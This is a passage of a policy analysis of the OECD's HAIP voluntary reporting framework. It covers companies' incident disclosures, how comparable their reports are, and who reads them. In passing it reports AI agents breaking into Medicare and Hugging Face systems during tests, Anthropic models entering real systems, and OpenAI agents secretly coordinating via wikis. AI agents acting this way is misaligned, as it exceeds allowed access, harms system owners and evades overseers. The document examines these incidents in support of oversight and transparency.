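Microsoft was also the only one of the five to describe a whole year's incidents. It wrote that in 2024 no "incident-level events" resulted from malfunctions or ordinary use of its AI, and that every one involved people trying to misuse its products or get around their security. Microsoft did not define "incident-level" or give the number of events, which could be three or 300, so it is unclear how strongly this suggests that misuse is a bigger problem than malfunction. It did report other counts, including 396 cases that employees sent for review as sensitive uses of AI and 6,798 attendees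 at its responsible AI training sessions.

Google linked to a status page for its cloud services and to an example on its company blog, which its answer did not name or describe. OpenAI linked to posts about misuse it had stopped, including one on a covert Iranian influence operation, but did not describe any incident itself. OpenAI and Microsoft both chose cases in which outsiders had abused their products, and neither described an incident caused by its own error.

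| Company | How outsiders can report | Records | Escalation rule or deadline | Sharing among developers | Real incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Disclosure policy, feedback form, bug bounty | Logs and root-cause reviews | None given | "Industry groups" | Links to posts on misuse |
| Google | Reward programme, ratings in products | Not described | None given | Forum agreement | One link |
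| Microsoft | Researcher portal, feedback in products, bug bounty | Reviews, with repairs ranked by severity | "Triage bar", not defined | Forum agreement | One case described |
| Anthropic | Link to its website | Link to its website | None given | Forum agreement | None |
| Amazon | Bug bounties, disclosure programmes | Procedures mentioned | Procedures mentioned | The Forum, but not the agreement | None |

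### The OECD's other work on incidents

The five companies were fairly open about their incident reporting channels but much less open about what had been reported through them. The OECD's summary of the first 20 reports described "a cultural shift towards voluntary transparency", with companies' openness adding to regulation, but the evidence for this shift is weak on incidents.

Separately, the OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents*, based on the work of an expert group, sets out 29 criteria for describing individual incidents. If companies and governments used the same criteria, they could combine their records and see, for instance, whether one kind of failure was becoming more common. The framework drew on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, according to the database's founder.

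The OECD has hardly connected this work to the HAIP questionnaire. Version 2.0 mentions the OECD's incident site as an example of an initiative that companies might work with, but the OECD doesn't ask them to use the common format when they answer the incident questions.

A third OECD project, the AI incidents monitor, does name incidents. It shares a website with the HAIP reports and uses AI to summarise news articles about harm and near-harm. One entry, the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), records that Anthropic's models got into the real systems of three organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity tests between April and July 2026. Anthropic then paused some training and tightened its security.

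The monitor can include only what the press has found out, so it can't replace companies' own accounts. Its summaries also need checking. The OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) states as fact that OpenAI dissolved its preparedness team, though OpenAI disputes this. The OECD warns readers not to treat the entries as its official view. Still, someone researching Anthropic's incidents would learn more from this one short entry than from all of the company's 2025 HAIP answers on the subject.

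### OpenAI's answers and the events of 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The Hugging Face break-in followed in July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills.

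In a third case, Reuters reported that a swarm of OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki. On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used wiki sites as improvised message boards, and said that such incidents called for more transparency, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). By 16 October the company had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

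OpenAI's 2025 answers about record-keeping are reasonably consistent with what it published later. It told the OECD that it logs significant incidents and reviews them afterwards, and in 2026 it published cases that were several months old. It may have had to reconstruct some of these records later, but it must have kept enough evidence to do so.

The answers about informing others of incidents are weaker. Under 4f, OpenAI said it shares incident information "when appropriate" with groups such as business customers, partners and researchers, with regulators where the law requires it, and with the public when an incident has a broader impact. This list doesn't include the owner of a system that an OpenAI agent has broken into, unless the owner is also a customer or regulator. In April 2025 OpenAI was probably thinking of flaws in its own products and criminals misusing them, neither of which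 resembles what happened to Medicare.

The list of groups in version 2.0 has the same gap. It includes suppliers, auditors, the media and people "indirectly impacted", but not organisations that a company's AI has directly harmed. The company would have to add them under "other".

The Australian government waited between two and four months to be told of the breach. OpenAI's report to the OECD set no deadline for notification, so the delay did not break any promise in it. The length of the delay alone does not show which step went wrong. If OpenAI noticed the breach in June, it was slow to tell the government, but if it noticed only at the end of August, its monitoring was at fault and its notification may have been quick. A good incident report would give the dates when the company noticed the breach and when it told the victim.

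After the wiki incident, OpenAI said in September 2026 that neither it nor the wider AI community had a clear standard for reporting misalignment, and promised a framework for doing so, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Seventeen months earlier, the OECD had asked OpenAI whether it shares information about incidents and reports them publicly. OpenAI's answer began with "Yes" and added that it assesses the appropriate level of disclosure. The later statement suggests that it had no settled way of deciding what to disclose about misbehaviour by its own agents.

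The Next Web pointed out that OpenAI had signed up to one standard, the European Union's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. But messages on a disused wiki do not clearly fit any of the code's categories, since they caused no security breach and no measurable harm. OpenAI was therefore right that there is a gap, and it matters because agents that secretly coordinate without hurting anyone may give the best warning of agents that will cause harm.

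The OECD published OpenAI's second report on 2 October and lists it under the third quarter of 2026. That quarter included the Hugging Face break-in, the statement about the wikis and the notice to Australia. Yet OpenAI could have answered every question in version 2.0 without mentioning any of them. Questions 2.B and 13 cover only what happens after deployment, and the model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Question 23 also applies before deployment, but it covers only how the organisation keeps and uses its records.

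The same limit applies to Anthropic, whose models entered the three organisations' systems during tests. The OECD lists Anthropic's second report under the second quarter of 2026, so the company may have written it before anyone noticed the breaches. If so, readers could wait until the middle of 2027 for an account of them, because reporting is annual.

Version 2.0 has checkboxes for limits on internet access during tests (question 8) and for the ability to interrupt an agent in the middle of a task (question 13). OpenAI and Anthropic could probably have ticked the first box truthfully before their models broke out, since a company can have such limits and still set up one test wrongly. It would have been more useful to ask how often the limits had failed.

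### Should an annual report include incidents?

A company could reasonably reply that HAIP reports were never meant for announcing incidents. The OECD describes the framework as a way to report on "practices and policies", with incident reporting as one of the areas covered. An annual questionnaire is also too slow to serve as a warning. Other organisations needed to know about the Hugging Face break-in within hours or days, but the OECD took more than three months to publish some of the reports it released in October.

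Research on incident reporting partly supports this view. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares the designs of nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries on seven points, including who receives the reports, whether near misses count, whether the people reporting can stay anonymous and what happens after a report is made. The HAIP framework does badly on most of these points as a way to report incidents. Companies cannot report anonymously, because the OECD publishes every answer under the company's name, and the OECD does not investigate what it receives.

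But the reply applies only to news of incidents. A deadline for telling victims and a rule about which incidents must reach the chief executive are policies, so they belong in a report on policies. All five companies left them out. If OpenAI had told the OECD in 2025 that it would notify the owner of any affected system within a week of noticing a breach, Australia could have held it to that. The OECD, which can remove a company whose conduct is out of line with its report, could also have checked whether OpenAI kept that commitment.

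An annual report is also a suitable place for a company to state how many serious incidents it had that year, how long it typically took to notice them and how long it took to tell those affected. These figures would come too late to help with any single incident, but they would show whether the policies described in the rest of the report work. A company that looks harder for incidents will find more, so a higher total does not necessarily mean worse practices. OpenAI has published 19 cases, for example, but that does not show that it is less safe than a company that has published one. If companies were penalised for reporting incidents openly, they would soon disclose less.

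Some incident details are more useful to attackers than others. Describing an unrepaired flaw is dangerous, which is why security researchers normally give a company time to fix a problem before they publish it. The OECD's rule against including sensitive information makes sense for such details. But an attacker gains almost nothing from the number of incidents in a year, or from the date a company told a victim about a breach it has since repaired.

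Anthropic used a compromise elsewhere when it published a risk report in August 2026 with one incident blacked out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Readers know that an incident occurred but not what it was, and an outside auditor could ask to see the redacted text. The HAIP questionnaire has no field where a company could disclose an incident while withholding its details.

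Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from disclosing incidents more than fear of hackers does. A written admission can help someone sue, so legal departments have good reason to prefer phrases like "when appropriate". The founder of the AI Incident Database writes that efforts to collect safety data are probably at an impasse, and that companies need to bring their legal and engineering departments closer together. A questionnaire cannot do that, but if the OECD asked every reporting company for the same few figures, its lawyers would at least have to decide whether to leave an answer visibly blank.

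## How far the reports can be compared with one another

A reader can fairly compare two companies' answers only if both cover the same subject, use the same unit, describe the same period and appear in the reports themselves. Few pairs of first-round reports meet all four conditions. Version 2.0 makes answers easier to count but often does little to make them comparable. On one basic security question, it makes comparison harder.

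### What a comparison needs

Suppose two developers report how often they review their security. One reviews the whole company every year, and the other reviews a single product every month. The monthly reviewer looks more careful, but it may never check the rest of its systems. To avoid mistakes like this, a reader needs to know that both answers:

- cover the same thing, such as a whole company or one model
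- use the same unit, such as reviews per year
- describe the same period, because models and practices change quickly
- are in the reports, so that later readers see what the companies submitted.

If any of these is missing, a difference between two answers may come from how the companies filled in the form. This happened in the first round. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?*, a comment piece on the OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports, Hersey (2025) attributed the "wide variance" among them partly to the unstructured form.

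### The first 24 reports

The most thorough check so far is the January 2026 study by Bogen and colleagues at Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology. They read the 24 reports available by late November 2025 and earlier analyses of them, then added interviews and a survey. Their appendix gives each report's length but not how they classified its scope, so checking those classifications requires rereading the reports.

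The shortest report, from the consultancy Data Privacy and AI, had nine pages, and the longest, from Microsoft, had 60. Half had 17 pages or fewer. Length is a poor guide to how much an organisation does about risk. Fayston Preparatory School's report, at 14 pages, was longer than Anthropic's, at ten.

Thirteen reports covered the whole company, ten mixed company-wide policies with details of particular models, and one focused on a single model. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers and six mainly as deployers, while the other ten mixed the two or took some other approach. Some had told the OECD that they were unsure which approach it wanted.

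These splits greatly reduce the number of fair comparisons. Of the 276 possible pairs among the 24 reports, only 78 consist of two reports that cover the whole company, and only 43 consist of two developers' reports or two deployers' reports. Mixed reports can still match on some questions, but the reader has to check them answer by answer. Scope matters because a company reporting on its best-known model can describe its most careful testing, while one reporting on everything it makes should be describing its usual testing.

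Units are an even bigger problem because the reports contain so few quantities. Bogen and colleagues found that organisations described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave error rates or benchmark scores. OpenAI, for example, named three quantitative measures it uses but gave no values for them: how often outputs are flagged, scores for output quality, and differences in performance between demographic groups. It warned that some risks are hard to quantify and that a score may need rechecking when a model changes. Both points are fair, but a dated score with a warning would still be more useful than the name of a measure.

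The first-round reports were more comparable in timing. Sixteen of the 25 reports on the OECD list came out between 5 and 23 April 2025. Among the large American companies, the main exception was Amazon, whose report appeared six months after Microsoft's. Some reports also contained much older information, such as OpenAI's figures on testers for GPT-4o.

The OECD published the second-round reports of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on the same day, but it lists OpenAI's under the third quarter, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the other two under the second. Anyone comparing the three companies' answers on incidents could easily mistake this difference in timing for a difference in openness.

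Reports often failed the last condition, that the answer should be in the report. About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links, and about a third referred readers to their own earlier answers. Internal references are less of a problem because the text is in the same document, but they can still point to an answer that lacks the information. Google twice referred readers to its answer to question 1d for its information-sharing agreement with other developers, but that answer is just "yes", and the agreement appears in a comments box at the end of the section.

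Bogen and colleagues also found that the reports differed by type of organisation. Telecoms operators and IT services firms described AI governance as part of their existing risk management and wrote little about the risks of frontier models. Many smaller developers described their testing in detail but wrote less about governance, and some mixed real information with self-promotion. The developers of the largest models either wrote at length about their institutions but vaguely about how their policies work in practice, or referred readers elsewhere. The companies under the most scrutiny, which also had the staff to answer fully, sometimes gave the least detail. Differences between a telecoms operator's report and a frontier developer's may therefore reflect how the companies write more than the risks they face.

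### Plans and practices

Bogen and colleagues found that most reports do not separate existing measures from planned ones. This makes comparisons unreliable even when the other conditions hold, because a company describing planned measures can look just as careful as one describing measures already in place.

In its answer on security, for example, OpenAI listed six measures for protecting advanced AI infrastructure, including "trusted computing" for AI chips and guarantees that networks are isolated. OpenAI wrote that it had published these measures but did not say which it had put in place.

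Elsewhere in the same report, OpenAI made the distinction properly. In its answer about standards, it listed ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, as "currently under review for future alignment". Google wrote that its cloud service, its Gemini app and its Workspace office software were already certified under that standard. This is one of the few points on which the two companies' positions in April 2025 can be compared clearly, because both named the same outside standard and made clear how far they had got with it.

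Version 2.0 could easily hide this difference. Question 25 has a single box for "ISO/IEC standards", with 42001 and the older security standard 27001 as examples. OpenAI reported that it was already aligned with 27001, so both companies would tick the box based on their 2025 practices. Readers would see the difference only if the companies explained it in the text field that follows.

A few of the OECD's questions let organisations report that a measure is not yet in place. In question 26.A, on telling people they are dealing with an AI, the OECD invites organisations to mention measures that are planned or in testing. Question 14.A, on controls for AI agents, has a box for "Not currently implemented". The security questions have neither, although the gap between a plan and a working measure can be very large in security.

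### Answers that consist only of links

Organisations differed in how they used links, according to Bogen and colleagues. Some added them to a full answer as further reading, some gave them instead of an answer, and some hardly used them. Larger companies, which have more public documents to point to, tended to link more.

The ten-page report by Anthropic (2025) is the clearest case of links in place of answers. Of its 39 answers, 33 do little or nothing more than link to another page, usually on the company's Transparency Hub. They include the answer to question 2g, on information security.

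The other six answers have some content, and a couple are quite good. Anthropic said it tells people they are dealing with an AI when they sign up for Claude, in its terms of service, and through reminders in conversations that Claude can make mistakes. It also said all staff have security and privacy training when they join and every year after. These answers are only a few sentences long, so answering more of the questions in the same way would have taken little work.

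Many of the links lead to the same page, and the report gives the name of the section to look for. If Anthropic renames or merges a section, the reader has to guess which section now contains the answer.

A change to the content of a linked page is worse, because the reader may not notice it. For question 2d, on data quality and bias, Anthropic directed readers to a section of its hub for "the latest information about training data and bias evaluation results". When it submitted the report, its current system card was for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic has released newer models since, so the link should now lead to results for those. Anthropic's April 2025 answer therefore changes whenever the company updates the page, though the report keeps its original date. The hub's page on risk assessment has already changed in this way, as its reference to the California law SB 53 shows.

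Readers then cannot compare Anthropic with OpenAI as they were in April 2025, or see what Anthropic changed between its first and second reports. The OECD would also have trouble removing a company for departing from its report, because it would first have to establish what the linked pages contained at the time.

A reader could look for an archived copy of the hub, but would have to choose a date. Anthropic's report, for example, is dated 22 April 2025 in the PDF and 15 April in the web version, although the text is the same. A week's difference rarely matters, but it would if the company had edited the page in between.

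There is still a good case for linking. A company that answers to several governments and voluntary schemes can update one page instead of correcting the same paragraph in several places. Bogen and colleagues accept that collecting information in lasting public pages is an established practice, and the framework's designers wanted to spare companies duplicate work. Copied text also goes out of date, as happened when OpenAI described a risk scorecard it had just retired. Anthropic's hub is probably a better guide to its current practices than a report from 2025.

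These advantages mostly help readers who want to know about one company now. Comparing reports requires text that stays the same, and some links provide it. OpenAI linked to system cards for named models and to the 12 February 2025 edition of its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Readers can be fairly confident of finding the same text later, although companies occasionally revise system cards, as OpenAI did with the one for GPT-6 Astra.

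Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations answer inside the form, copying and pasting if necessary, and briefly explain what each link contains. The OECD could also save a copy of every linked page on the day it publishes a report. Companies could then keep maintaining a single page, and readers would still have a fixed text to compare.

### Two plain questions about security

Two parts of question 2g make a useful test because they are simple. In version 1, the OECD asked organisations how often they review their security measures and whether they have a programme for detecting insider threats, meaning staff or contractors who might steal or sabotage something. A complete answer could be "every six months" and "yes".

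OpenAI, Google and Anthropic should be among the easiest reporters to compare on these questions, because all three are American frontier developers that reported in the same month and have model weights worth stealing. In the table, a direct answer contains what the OECD asked for, and a partial answer addresses the question but leaves out the main fact.

| Company | How often it reviews security | Whether it has an insider-threat programme |
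|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Direct: continuous review, and an outside audit at least once a year | Direct: yes, with a dedicated team |
| Google | Partial: "routine" evaluations and audits, with no interval | Direct: yes, with a dedicated team |
| Anthropic | Link only | Link only |

OpenAI says it reviews its controls "continuously", which is hard to compare with what other developers report, but its audit has a definite frequency of once a year. Google wrote that its routine evaluations and audits "can involve" outside experts, but did not say how often they do.

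The difference between OpenAI's and Google's answers may well come from who drafted them. The answers do not show that OpenAI's security gets more regular outside attention, since Google's certification under ISO/IEC 42001 normally requires yearly visits from an outside auditor, although these cover AI management in general rather than security alone.

Answers to the insider-threat question were easier to compare, since OpenAI and Google both gave a clear yes. OpenAI said its programme includes staff education, access controls, monitoring for unusual activity and the ability to investigate. Google mentioned its team but did not describe the team's methods. Readers can therefore tell that both companies have a programme, but cannot compare the programmes' quality.

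For Anthropic, the link leads to a section called "Cybersecurity and Insider Threat Safeguards". The title suggests that the company has some kind of insider-threat programme, so counting the missing answer as a "no" would probably be wrong. But the title is the only evidence of this that the report gives.

Three pairs of companies and two questions make six possible comparisons. The reports support only one, between OpenAI and Google on insider threats, and the two companies tie.

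### Do tick-boxes solve the problem?

*Inside AI risk management*, a November 2026 article by OECD staff, argues that version 2.0 has made reported practices easier to compare because readers can see both how many organisations report a practice and how they carry it out. This version combines structured and open questions, an approach Bogen and colleagues had recommended. The boxes make answers much easier to count, but the two security questions show that this doesn't necessarily make them comparable.

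Version 2.0 should produce better information on insider threats. It has separate boxes for vetting staff before they start, monitoring for suspicious internal activity, training, and procedures for escalating a case. A reader could learn that one company vets its staff and another does not, which a simple yes would not show. Version 2.0 has no box for a dedicated team, which was the only measure that both OpenAI and Google chose to report in 2025.

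The OECD now collects less detail on how often organisations review their security measures. It used to ask for the frequency, but now it offers a box for those that "regularly review" them. OpenAI could tick this box for its yearly audits and Google for its routine ones, and a company that moved from yearly to monthly reviews would tick it both times. Organisations can still give an interval under question 7A, which asks how often they review their risk management practices. But that question covers the whole life of an AI system and asks for several other things, so many organisations will probably not mention security reviews there.

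Companies can also leave the boxes in question 11 empty, because the instructions let them describe their overall approach to security under "Other" instead. An empty box therefore does not mean that a company lacks the practice, and a company could still answer with little more than a link.

Even when everyone uses the boxes, some will tell readers very little. Almost any large company can say that it reviews its security regularly or trains its staff. Entropy, a measure from information theory, puts a number on this. It is the average amount of information, in bits, that a reader gains from learning whether a particular organisation ticked a box. If a share *p* of organisations tick it, the entropy is:

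H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a tick-box answer is zero if every developer ticks the box, because the reader could already predict the answer, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit if half do. If 95% tick it, the entropy is about 0.29 bits, so a reader would need three or four such boxes, all independent, to learn as much as from one that half the developers tick.

For example, 20 organisations can be paired in 190 ways. If 19 of them tick a box, the answers differ in only 19 pairs, because the one organisation that left it blank differs from each of the others. If ten tick it, the answers differ in 100 pairs.

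*Governing agentic AI*, an OECD article from December 2026, gives some tallies from the 31 second-round reports published in October. These tallies concern AI agents rather than security. The entropy figures below are calculated from the article's counts, and the first and last rows are illustrative.

| What organisations report | Share | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| A practice that nearly everyone has (illustrative) | 19 of 20 | 0.29 bits |
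| Building or using AI agents | 26 of 31 | 0.64 bits |
| Specific practices for identifying risks from agents | 20 of 26 | 0.78 bits |
| Assessing the whole system around an agent | 8 of 26 | 0.89 bits |
| How agents fit into risk management over a system's life | 16 of 26 | 0.96 bits |
| A practice that half have (illustrative) | 10 of 20 | 1.00 bit |

None of the real tallies is close to the 95% case, so at least on agents, the OECD has found questions that organisations answer differently. But the two most informative tallies do not match any box on the form. Eight organisations assess the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can reach and the other systems it connects to, as well as the model. The OECD's staff must have identified these eight from their written answers. One of them, a firm with fewer than ten people, checks each AI tool for "what it could do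 without human action", a detail that a ticked box could not have conveyed.

High entropy also doesn't guarantee that the answers are informative. If half the reporters tick a box because they understand a term differently from the other half, the entropy is a full bit, but the reader learns only how they interpreted the question. This could easily happen with the box for internal red-teaming, because its definition is narrow. In other cases, the same tick covers very different situations. All 26 organisations that build or use agents would answer "yes" to question 14, though some have a few internal research agents and others have agent features in thousands of product releases.

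A box that nearly every company ticks can still show the OECD that a practice has become normal, which helps with its aim of spreading good practice. If only one company in 20 leaves such a box empty, that company should stand out. On security, though, the reader first has to check whether the company wrote its answer under "Other".

The boxes would be more useful if readers could limit them to similar organisations. Bogen and colleagues suggested letting users filter reports by type of organisation, size and topic. Version 2.0 collects each reporter's role and, optionally, its size. But the OECD's site lets readers browse by keyword, country and reporting period, so anyone who wants to compare only model developers has to pick them out by hand.

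More specific checkbox options would also make the reports easier to compare. For security reviews, the OECD could replace "regularly" with a choice of monthly, quarterly, yearly or less often, and ask whether the reviewer comes from outside the company. Companies could answer just as quickly, and their answers would probably vary more. Some companies might object because those differences would be visible. Bogen and colleagues warn that companies may be reluctant to support stronger comparisons if these would expose gaps between their practices and those of their peers.

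## Who could use the reports, and for which decisions

A report that is hard to compare with others can still be useful if it contains something that could change a reader's decision. The first organizations to report differed on who their readers were. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025) interviewed staff at 11 of them for *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* and found five intended audiences: international bodies, national policymakers, business partners, the general public and the company's own employees.

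The developers' own employees seem to have benefited most so far, mostly before the reports were published. There is no known public example of a government or buyer basing a decision on a HAIP report.

| Reader | Example of a decision | Facts needed | What the reports supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company buying AI | Which supplier's system should answer customers' insurance questions | Error rates, use of customers' data, deadline for reporting a breach | Some facts on data |
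| A government official | Whether the law should set a deadline for reporting AI break-ins | Present practice, time needed, cost | Present practice |
| Another developer | Whether to copy Microsoft's way of following up incidents | How it works, cost, results | How it works |
| A researcher | Whether to call a practice common | A fair sample and proof of the practice | Claims by volunteers |
| The reporter's own staff | Which gaps in risk management to fix first | Who does what in each department | Staff collect these facts while writing |

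### A company choosing a supplier

Suppose an insurer has to choose between OpenAI and Google. It wants to know how often each system gives wrong answers about insurance, whether the supplier will train models on customers' messages, and how soon the supplier would tell it about a breach. The 2025 reports contain no error rates for insurance questions and no deadlines for telling customers about a breach. OpenAI's report describes an opt-out from training for ChatGPT users, but the insurer would still have to read the terms for business customers.

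An insurer that required ISO/IEC 42001 certification would have had a clear reason to choose Google over OpenAI, which did not yet have it.

Bogen and colleagues list information that would help companies deploying AI to choose a supplier, including test results, a system's limits and suitable uses, the origin of its data, and evidence of outside audits. Large buyers can often get such information privately. The OECD found that companies selling to other businesses disclose it mainly through contracts, and a bank that spends millions on software can insist on answers to its own questions.

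Public reports should therefore matter more to small buyers, who have less bargaining power. Many companies have not begun to ask their suppliers about AI. *AI gains ground in third-party due diligence as vendor AI oversight trails* (Jaeger, 2026) covers a survey in which only 38% of organisations tracked how their suppliers and other third parties use or govern AI. For the other organisations, the OECD's questionnaire may be more useful than developers' answers to it. A buyer could copy the ten questions it cares about, send them to each supplier and write the replies into the contract.

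### A government official

The reports would help a little an official who is considering a law that requires developers to notify, within a fixed time, the owner of any system their AI agents break into. None of the five large developers examined above gave a deadline for telling anyone about an incident, which suggests that voluntary practice has not produced a standard deadline. The official would also want to know how long notification takes and what it costs, but the reports don't include either figure.

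Officials should also remember that some companies write their reports to influence them. Several of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed hoped their reports would help shape regulation. At a University of Tokyo event in November 2025, Miho Naganuma of NEC said the company joined partly because it expected the HAIP discussions to match future Japanese policy and wanted industry's views included early (Tokyo College, *Building Trust through AI Governance and Transparency*, 2026). This isn't improper, but a company that opposes a legal deadline has little reason to report that it could meet one.

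Reports could also serve as evidence against a company. Ema and colleagues' *Transparency and Integrity in HAIP Reporting Framework* (2025), a set of slides for government safety institutes, gives public authorities and courts the job of stopping "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", a phrase from American consumer law. A company might break such a law by falsely stating that it audits its security every year, but almost certainly not by stating that it takes security seriously.

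Officials who buy AI systems need much the same facts as the insurer. They may also have to justify their choice to a losing bidder, and an answer that the OECD has not verified would be weak support. A report also does not prove that a supplier obeys the law. Arisa Ema, who led the Tokyo research, said at the November event that reporting can help a company prepare for Japan's AI Act but does not in itself amount to compliance.

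### Other developers and researchers

Among outside readers, developers get the most from the reports. For example, Microsoft's practice of checking similar services after an incident takes one paragraph to explain, and a competitor could try it the next day. The competitor would not know how often these checks find anything, but the idea is easy enough to test.

Some developers also read each other's reports. A few of Ema and colleagues' interviewees had done so and remarked that the level of detail "varies widely". Some suggested a word or page limit because long reports are hard to read. Ema and colleagues have since produced a handbook and a worksheet for organizations reporting for the first time, with templates that draw on earlier reports. These should spread good practice, but a company could also copy an answer without doing the work behind it. There is no published example of a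 developer changing its practice after reading another's report.

Researchers could use the reports to study how common a practice is. OECD staff did this when they tallied practices for managing AI agents in the second-round reports. The tallies are good evidence of what the reporting organizations claim, but poor evidence about companies in general, because reporting is voluntary and companies with weak practices have a reason not to report.

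Researchers can at least compare dated statements, such as Google's answer about its model cards, with later events. They will soon have more material, as the OECD plans a longer analysis of reports submitted by 15 January 2027.

### The reporter's own staff

The people who write a report may learn more from it than its readers do. A manager deciding which gaps in risk management to fix first needs facts from several departments, and the questionnaire gives them a reason to collect those facts. The OECD recorded that several participants found unexpected value in this work, which clarified people's roles and improved communication between technical, legal and executive teams.

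Speakers at the November event gave more detail. Naohiro Furukawa, who had been solely responsible for AI governance at the Japanese AI company ABEJA since 2020, said that writing the report made him notice things he had overlooked. Rakuten, the online retailer, found it could extend many of its existing IT controls to AI. At Fujitsu, one employee coordinated answers from research, ethics, quality and security teams and from overseas offices.

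KDDI, the telecoms operator, prepared its report faster. Its coordinator, Koichi Takagi, replaced "your organization" in each question with the company's name and had ChatGPT and similar tools draft the answers, which colleagues then reviewed. He said this worked well because answering HAIP's questions mostly means rearranging information a company has already published. This was a sensible way to save time, but if a chatbot can draft a report from public web pages, outsiders will learn little from it that they could not have found themselves. Staff may also skip the conversations that made the exercise worthwhile at other companies.

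This evidence is encouraging but limited. The event record includes no specific gap that a speaker's company had closed as a result of reporting. The organisers had asked three of the eight companies to talk specifically about benefits, and each speaker had one minute. Furukawa's account is probably the most convincing, because he admitted missing something.

### What the survey and the interviews can show

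Bogen and colleagues surveyed the AI community and received 110 responses. They recruited whoever was easy to reach through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels (a convenience sample). Researchers were the largest group among respondents who gave their affiliation. About half of the respondents were familiar with the framework but did not know it in detail.

A sample like this is good for collecting ideas and complaints, especially since most of the questions were open-ended. It cannot show what share of AI buyers or officials know about HAIP. The true share is probably well below half, since people in AI policy groups on Slack are more likely than most to have heard of it. The answers also don't clearly distinguish familiarity from detailed knowledge, because the published questionnaire asked only for a yes or no on familiarity.

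The survey asked respondents who knew the framework whether other organisations' reports were useful for setting their own policies, and what information in them helped with choosing partners. It also asked organisations that had submitted reports whether the process had helped change their policies. But the published study gives no tallies for these answers, so we don't know how many respondents found a report useful.

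The study also discloses that three companies it covers, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, give Brookings unrestricted funding, and that one of its ten authors, Joshua Meltzer, has since joined Amazon Web Services to work on AI policy. Brookings says donations do not influence its findings. The study criticises large developers for vague answers, which counts against a simple bias in their favour. The ties matter more for the study's premise that voluntary reporting is worth improving, because companies generally prefer voluntary schemes to binding rules.

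Ema and colleagues mostly interviewed the people who had written the answers, for 30 to 45 minutes per company, and promised them anonymity. Such interviews are a good way to learn why companies take part and which questions confused them. They don't show whether anyone outside the companies used the reports, and because of the anonymity, readers can't check a remark against the company's report.

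Seven of the 11 companies in the sample were Japanese and four American, and Bogen and colleagues class all 11 as large. The sample included none of the five small and medium-sized organisations among the first 19 reporters, mostly because they did not reply. The OECD now particularly wants small and medium-sized companies to report, but it is relying on research that barely covered them.

### Has anyone used a report to decide something?

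Bogen and colleagues recommend that governments and large deployers consider how good reports could count in procurement, partnership or funding decisions. The recommendation suggests that this was rare or unknown in January 2026, and they name no government or buyer that had done it. Private examples may well exist, since companies seldom explain publicly why they chose a supplier.

NTT has come closest to describing a decision influenced by a HAIP report. Its representative at the November event, Muneki Nemoto, said that more global companies were consulting NTT and more institutional investors were making enquiries. He linked this to the company's efforts to publicise its work, including talks at events, so the report may have played only a small part. The enquiries also don't show that anyone used the report to make a decision.

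Investors would be valuable readers. One of Ema and colleagues' interviewees thought investor interest could strongly motivate companies. But Caira, Fitzjohn-Sykes, Fehlinger and colleagues (2026), in *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?*, wrote that investors had no common disclosure framework or comparable indicators for judging whether AI companies are trustworthy. Their article appeared on the OECD's website ten days after the OECD published 31 reports based on a common questionnaire. Even people who work with the OECD do not seem to think the collection meets investors' needs yet.

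### Does reporting improve practice or presentation?

Supporters can argue that reporting is useful even if few outsiders read the results. Ema and colleagues think the process leads organisations to re-examine how they govern AI. Haruki Kojima of Microsoft Japan told the November event that a shared framework gives people inside and outside a company a common language, which is valuable while everyone is still working out how to govern AI agents. Goldman (2026), writing on behalf of Salesforce in *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage*, argues that countries define risk and transparency differently and that a common framework would reduce the confusion.

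Speed is another advantage. The OECD launched a revised questionnaire with questions on agents within 16 months of the first, and few legislatures could move that fast. Companies that face the same question every year may also start to feel they should have a good answer. A safety manager who wants an escalation rule can tell the board that the OECD asks about one and that competitors will see the answer.

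This is plausible, and researchers could now test it. Sixteen organisations have reported twice, so researchers could look for practices that appear only in the second reports and ask each organisation when and why it introduced them. The new questionnaire would complicate the comparison, but the interviews would help.

Sceptics think companies will learn to give vaguer answers. When nobody checks a report, its value to the company depends on how well it reads. A company that admits it has no escalation rule looks worse than one that claims "mature" incident management, and its managers will notice this before they write the next report. Bogen and colleagues broadly support the framework, but they too warn that people may see the reports as "one more compliance effort or public relations exercise".

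The first round gives the sceptics some support, since several of the companies with the most staff wrote the least informative answers, though fear of lawsuits could explain this equally well. The best evidence for reporting is about how companies benefit from writing their answers, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the sceptics' best evidence, which is about what outsiders can learn from reading them. A company could get much of the internal benefit by filling in the form without publishing it, although a public deadline probably helps the coordinator get replies from busy colleagues.

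### The dispute over ranking

On 3 June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented evaluation criteria and a sample ranking at a meeting of reporters, officials and academics in Tokyo. Some participants objected strongly. According to the OECD, participants thought that ranking could penalise honesty and discourage companies from taking part.

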